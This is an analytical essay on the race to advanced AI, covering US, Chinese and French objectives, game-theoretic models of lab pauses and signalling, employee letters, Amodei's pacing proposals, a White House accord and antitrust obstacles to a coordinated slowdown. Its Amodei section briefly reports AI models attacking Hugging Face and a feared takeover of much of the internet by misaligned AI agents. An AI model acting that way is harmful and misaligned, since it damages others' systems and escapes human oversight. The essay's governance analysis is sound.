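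The US federal budget doesn't look like a Manhattan Project for AI. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and similar equipment. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are about sixty times as large, though they cover several years. The government helps with permits, power and export policy, but private companies decide how fast to train their models. This is a problem for two-state models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that countries guide these choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. In the United States, the government could move those resources only if the companies agreed or it forced them.

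Sagan's domestic politics model helps explain why a government might describe AI as a race. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying that presents AI as a race with China comes from the technology industry, which gains from lighter regulation and knows more about AI than the officials it lobbies. They compare this to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the lobbyists surely believe what they say, but a government can adopt the language of a race because it suits important supporters, then drop the policies that go with it when a different supporter wants to sell chips to China.

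The United States probably wants to be ahead of China in AI, for security and status. It also wants money from selling AI and chips, and when these goals conflict, neither consistently takes priority.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's most important recent AI plan is about using the technology. In August 2025 its State Council, or cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A state that wanted growth would set targets like these, which have little to do with building the first superintelligence.

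Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing. Its leaders don't talk publicly as though they want to reach superintelligence before the United States, and neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story about a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, which would be unlikely if China were racing in secret.

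China's attitude to American chips supports this reading. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government seems to have put independence from American suppliers ahead of speed, since otherwise it would have let the companies buy every chip they could get.

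The opposing case is that the Chinese state may not need to announce a race if its companies are running one, and it has the power to take over their work later. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited the roadmap as a reason the United States shouldn't pause alone, according to Roussel and colleagues. Another Chinese company's model, Kimi K3, has already reached the frontier.

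A shortage of chips could also explain the emphasis on adoption. A state that wanted to win the race to superintelligence but couldn't get enough computing power for the largest training runs would make the most of smaller models, give them away to gain users and build its own chips, much as China plans to. Abundant chips would help distinguish the two explanations, because China would use most of them to serve businesses and the public if it wanted growth, but would put far more of them into training if it wanted superintelligence.

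China seems to want foreigners to use its AI without being able to copy the most valuable parts. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls, published on 16 October, cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A state that valued AI only for growth would have less reason to restrict its export. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

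On balance, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' reading of the Chinese government, at least for now. It comes mostly from public documents, which are unlikely to reveal a secret programme, and it is weaker for the companies. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it believes that the United States already is.

### France and the fear of dependence

Smaller powers can't expect to beat the United States or China, but some still spend heavily on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France. The French armed forces ministry has also agreed to use models from Mistral, a well-known French AI company.

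France has faced a similar problem before, with nuclear weapons. Sagan writes that under the security model, strong states respond to a nuclear rival by building their own bomb, while weak states have to rely on an ally's. On this account, France built its own partly because it had reason to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend it once the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities. Relying on an American AI service carries a milder version of the same risk, because the US government can delay access to frontier models, as it did twice in the summer of 2026.

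Independence and international standing are different aims. A state that wants independence needs a good enough model that nobody else can switch off, and it could download one from China today. France's support for a national company, Mistral, suggests that it wants more than that, perhaps jobs or a place among the leading powers. France's independence is also incomplete, because the largest pledges in the €109 billion of AI investment that Macron announced came from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield, and Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips.

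A state with either aim could accept coming third, but it would oppose a common rule that reserved frontier AI for the countries that already have it. That might be the easiest rule for the United States and China to agree on.

### What each objective changes

A government that wants growth gives up little by accepting shared safety standards, so it may be eager to agree to them. A country that would enjoy 60% of the benefit of a rival's safe success has a W of 0.4. In the moratorium model, it would keep to a mutual pause at almost any C, because the threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.04. Common tests would also spare its exporters from satisfying a different regulator in every market. But a long halt would deprive such a country of years of higher output, so its government may be reluctant to agree to a moratorium.

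A state that wants prestige needs an achievement other people can recognise, so it will fund a spectacular demonstration before it funds testing that nobody outside will see. It may also rush to be first and then slow down, as the United States did after the 1969 Moon landing. With AI, slowing down then would be too late if the first success was the dangerous one. Safety can bring prestige as well. Britain couldn't lead the world in building AI, but in 2023 it hosted the first global summit on AI safety and founded an early government institute to test models.

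For a ruler who cares most about staying in power, an AI that nobody controls is a threat to the regime, no matter who built it. This raises C and should make the Chinese Communist Party, for example, more cautious about superintelligence than a simple race model predicts. However, much of the control the Party wants is over what people read and say, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics would not necessarily accept being shut down. The desire to stay in power also gives a ruler a reason to want powerful AI that obeys. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate enough power to destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

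A government divided among agencies and companies may have no single objective. For example, three groups of officials might have to choose among banning chip sales to a rival, allowing them, and negotiating a joint limit on AI.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Ban | Joint limit | Sell |
| Trade officials | Sell | Ban | Joint limit |
| Safety officials | Joint limit | Sell | Ban |

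Two of the three groups prefer a ban to a joint limit, two prefer a joint limit to selling, and two prefer selling to a ban. Whichever option the government chooses, a majority prefers another. No payoff function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to score a ban both above and below selling. The policy will depend on which two options come up for decision and which groups take part.

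American chip policy since 2025 looks like this, though a single president changing his mind would look the same from outside. Even Apollo showed some of it. Kennedy called the 1962 meeting partly to find out what was going on at NASA, after the press reported, apparently based on what the NASA official in charge of the Moon programme had said, that the programme was in trouble and needed more money.

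## Agreements between players who want different things

Two labs can both want a pause and still race, because neither knows what the other wants. In ikaxas's game, suppose both labs put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, value winning at 1 and value losing to the other at −1. They differ only in how they value a catastrophe, which is −9 for a cautious lab and −1 for a bold one, perhaps because the bold lab's owners can't lose more than they have invested.

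| | Cautious lab gets | Bold lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −1 | 0.6 |
| Both build | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Only its rival builds | −2.6 | −1 |

A cautious lab gains 1 by pausing instead of building if its rival pauses, and loses 0.8 if its rival builds. It should therefore pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. A bold lab does better by building, whatever its rival does.

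Suppose two cautious labs meet, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is cautious. A bold rival would certainly build, so each lab thinks the chance that the other will pause is at most 40%. Both build and get −1.8, although both would have kept an agreement worth 0.

An agreement can also fail because one lab doubts that the other trusts it. Suppose lab A becomes 60% sure that lab B is cautious, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that a cautious B would trust A enough to pause. A then puts the chance that B will pause at 42%, so it still builds.

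Even two bold labs would gain from a mutual pause, which gives each of them 0 instead of −0.2, but each would break it. A penalty of more than 0.8 for building would make pausing the best choice for both kinds of lab, whatever the rival did, so nobody would need to know which kind a lab was. Inspections without a penalty wouldn't be enough, because a bold lab will build if it is certain that its rival has paused. The penalty also has to be enforceable, and a government may struggle to fine a company that has just built superintelligence.

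### Acts a bold lab wouldn't copy

A cautious lab can't show that it is cautious just by saying so, because a bold lab would say the same. If a bold lab persuades a cautious rival to pause, it gets 0.6 by building alone instead of −0.2 from a mutual race. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that players can earn trust by giving up so much that someone who meant to cheat wouldn't do the same. One of his cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, without asking for anything in return. A government that planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

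Suppose each lab can make a public sacrifice before deciding whether to build, and cautious labs pause only if both have made it. Each lab still thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is cautious.

1. A cautious lab that makes the sacrifice has a 40% chance of getting 0 instead of −1.8, which is worth 0.72.
2. A bold lab that copies it has a 40% chance of getting 0.6 instead of −0.2, which is worth 0.32.
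3. A sacrifice that costs between 0.32 and 0.72 therefore separates the two. If it costs 0.5, two cautious labs end up with −0.5 each instead of −1.8.

A careful lab can give up less to show that it is careful if the same act would hurt a careless lab more. Letting inspectors in might lower a careful lab's payoff by 0.2 through leaks and delay, and a careless lab's by 0.5 because the inspectors would find more to object to. The careful lab can then prove that it is careful by giving up 0.2.

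Signals of caution stop working when only one decisive move remains, because a bold lab that fools its rival then stands to win everything. If the bold lab values winning at 3 instead of 1, and minds losing proportionally more, deceiving its rival is worth 0.96 to it. A cautious lab would give up at most 0.72 to earn its rival's trust, so the bold lab would copy any sacrifice the cautious lab was willing to make. Cautious labs therefore have to earn trust early, while there is still little to gain from cheating.

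### A reputation for restraint

Selfish players can also hold back for a long time if each has a reputation to protect. Without reputations, two selfish players who play a Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times will race in every round. Both race in the last round because they have no later rounds to consider. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

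In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson changed one assumption by supposing a small chance that a player was committed to "tit for tat", which means pausing at first and then copying the opponent's last move. A selfish player now has a reason to behave like a committed one, because racing would reveal that it is selfish and end a profitable truce. The economists proved that the number of rounds in which anyone races stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. Selfish players therefore pause in nearly every round of a long enough game.

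A rough calculation shows how long that might be. Suppose two bold labs face each other in every product cycle, with the payoffs in the table but only commercial stakes. One of them considers pausing until its rival races, instead of racing from the start. In the worst case, a selfish rival races immediately. Trying restraint lowers the lab's total payoff by 0.8 whichever kind of rival it has, but adds 0.2 per cycle if the rival is committed. If the chance of a committed rival is p, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the game lasts more than 4/p cycles. If p is 5%, the game must last more than 80 cycles, or over 13 years for labs with a major release every two months. If p is 40%, just over ten cycles are enough, or less than two years.

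Restraint still breaks down near the end, which does little harm when the stakes in each round are small. But if the last round decides who controls superintelligence, it matters more than all the others, and a reputation is useless afterwards. Labs can't tell from past restraint who would hold back in that round, because a bold lab protecting its reputation has behaved just like a cautious one until then. Two cautious labs that had identified each other earlier could still pause, since a mutual pause is an equilibrium for them even in a single round.

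### Why a bargain might fail

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when both could avoid the losses from war by agreeing on the likely result in advance. An AI race raises the same question. Suppose labs A and B are racing for a prize worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning, but racing carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. Racing is therefore worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Both would do better with any deal that avoided the catastrophe and gave A between 48% and 68% of the prize, with the rest going to B.

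Fearon gave three reasons why the parties might not reach such a deal. One is that they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Each lab knows its own unreleased models and can ask for a bigger share by exaggerating them. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands at least 56%, and no division satisfies both. Profit, market share and the wish to win all create this incentive to exaggerate, because each makes a larger share worth having. The incentive also makes it harder for labs to reassure each other, since seeming ready to race helps a lab get good terms but makes its rival less likely to trust it.

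Another obstacle is commitment, since a deal may collapse if one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop that side. A player that wants to win has a reason to break a deal when a short burst of speed could bring a decisive lead. A lab that pursues a mission and distrusts others may come to doubt its partner's safety and believe it has a duty to break the deal. Even a sincere chief executive can't control what future investors will demand. States have the most trouble with commitment, because no higher authority can enforce their agreements.

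The last obstacle is a prize that the parties can't divide. They can easily share customers and profits but not the status of being first, so a desire for prestige creates this problem, as does a state's wish for lasting dominance. Fearon thought indivisibility was rarely decisive, because the parties can draw lots or compensate the loser. But if two labs drew lots for who would build first, the loser might not keep its promise to wait, which is a commitment problem again. Concern with relative gains narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept, but it doesn't make a prize indivisible.

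### The letter from the labs' employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

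The list of names grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*; akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an early copy of the list). According to a count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 546 signatories were from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes the AI lab xAI, was missing.

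Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but this is weak evidence that they are cautious, because bold labs also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race and would gain from tools that could bind everyone. The endorsements count slightly against Deadlock preferences, since a company that wanted everyone to race would have had a reason to oppose the tools. They don't show whether either company would agree to use the tools.

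The individual signatures are a little more informative. On the first day 267 people signed anonymously, nearly a quarter of the total, which suggests that some of them expected trouble if they gave their names. These people are unlikely to have signed to impress anyone. But the wording left room for very different opinions, which makes each signature harder to interpret. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy civilisation, complained that the letter played down the danger. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and let more people sign.

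In the same month OpenAI, but not Anthropic, also signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models. An agreement to pace AI would be harder to enforce if the most capable models were free to download. A company can still sincerely support both letters, and OpenAI hasn't had to say which aim it would give up if they conflicted.

### Amodei's proposal

In September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risks. His plan had three steps.

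- Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic committed itself to doing immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

Letting in the evaluators was the only step that placed any burden on Anthropic before others had agreed. It is a reasonable signal, because a lab with more to hide would lose more by doing it. But a lab can let evaluators in and still train its next model at full speed, so this step doesn't show that Anthropic would give up its lead.

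The other steps would suit a lab that wanted to stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide more time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote this. A limit that kept the labs in their current order would appeal to a leader that wanted prestige or profit as well as to one that feared a catastrophe. The proposal would be better evidence of Anthropic's objective if it allowed rivals to catch up.

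Anthropic had made a different offer in June, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). This matches a cautious lab's preferences almost exactly. But the conditions were far from being met, so Anthropic could make the offer without having to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the offer was genuine, and predicted that Elon Musk would never slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

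Musk and Altman welcomed the September essay, but Pachocki had already gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him writing in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. This admission is more believable than praise for a rival's essay because it could embarrass his employer. But he was giving his own view, and OpenAI's investors may hold a different one.

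By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. The speed limits are the most revealing part because Anthropic's own plans depend on using AI to build better AI. A lab that cared only about winning would be taking a risk by asking for such limits, unless it expected Congress to ignore the request or thought the limits would hurt its rivals more.

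### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and a board that can supervise the company independently. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but has no legal force.

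The six companies agreed to the first deadlines on 3 December. Each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). There is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

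All six companies signed the Accord, so signing didn't distinguish cautious companies from bold ones. Even Nvidia signed, although it sells the chips that labs use to race. The commitments were a small burden compared with delaying a model, and Gan found that audits alone don't slow a race. The signatories' allies and critics also disagreed about the Accord's purpose. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

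Hiring an auditor is easy, so a company that missed the December deadline would reveal more than one that met it. A harder test will come when an auditor objects to a model its developer wants to release. The Accord doesn't test whether any of the companies would slow down to let safety work catch up.

On the day of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay looks like a costlier signal, since a listing would have brought in money and let employees sell their shares. But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With that much money available privately, a company that cared only about profit could also have afforded to wait.

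### What antitrust law allows

American competition law makes a binding pause harder to arrange. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn an agreement to restrict output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead explains that a joint promise to stop developing AI models looks very much like an agreement to restrict output. The commitments, verification and penalties needed to make a pause binding would also help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed.

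Even a court willing to consider safety might not accept it as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. AI labs could argue that a catastrophe is a different kind of danger, but they might spend years in court before learning whether that argument works, and would owe three times the damages if they lost.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement between the labs, but still risky.

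The law therefore still allows something like tit for tat, in which each lab slows down on its own and watches whether the others follow. The training pauses of summer 2026 and Anthropic's policy of matching careful competitors are the nearest examples so far. This kind of restraint is the most likely to fail when a decisive move is close. It also may not keep the labs out of court. In September, nine days after news of Amodei's essay appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at their subscribers' expense.

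AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies need an exemption less than they suggest, because existing law already offers several ways to work together on safety.

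The suspicion is reasonable, because firms that cared only about profit would want an exemption even if AI were perfectly safe. In Fershtman and Judd's market, two firms that each earn 0.111 by competing could each earn 0.125 by agreeing to sell less. But a lab that would lose by slowing down alone could ask for both an exemption and regulation in good faith, since either could slow its rivals.

Antitrust law can also serve as an excuse. A lab that wants to keep racing and a lab that can't safely sign an agreement may both say that their lawyers won't let them. But it doesn't stop either lab from slowing down alone or lobbying for a law that would bind every developer. Felstead regards such a law as the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order to stop aren't conspiring, but considers it unlikely in the near term.

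A cartel would much prefer an antitrust exemption over such a law, since it could then choose its own limits and drop them when they stopped being profitable. A lab that wants a slowdown for safety should accept limits set by others, even if they allow its rivals to catch up. Congress could test the companies' motives by offering a narrow exemption that covered only dangerous capabilities, required officials to attend the discussions and banned any talk of prices. A company that lost interest because of these terms probably wanted the exemption for the money.
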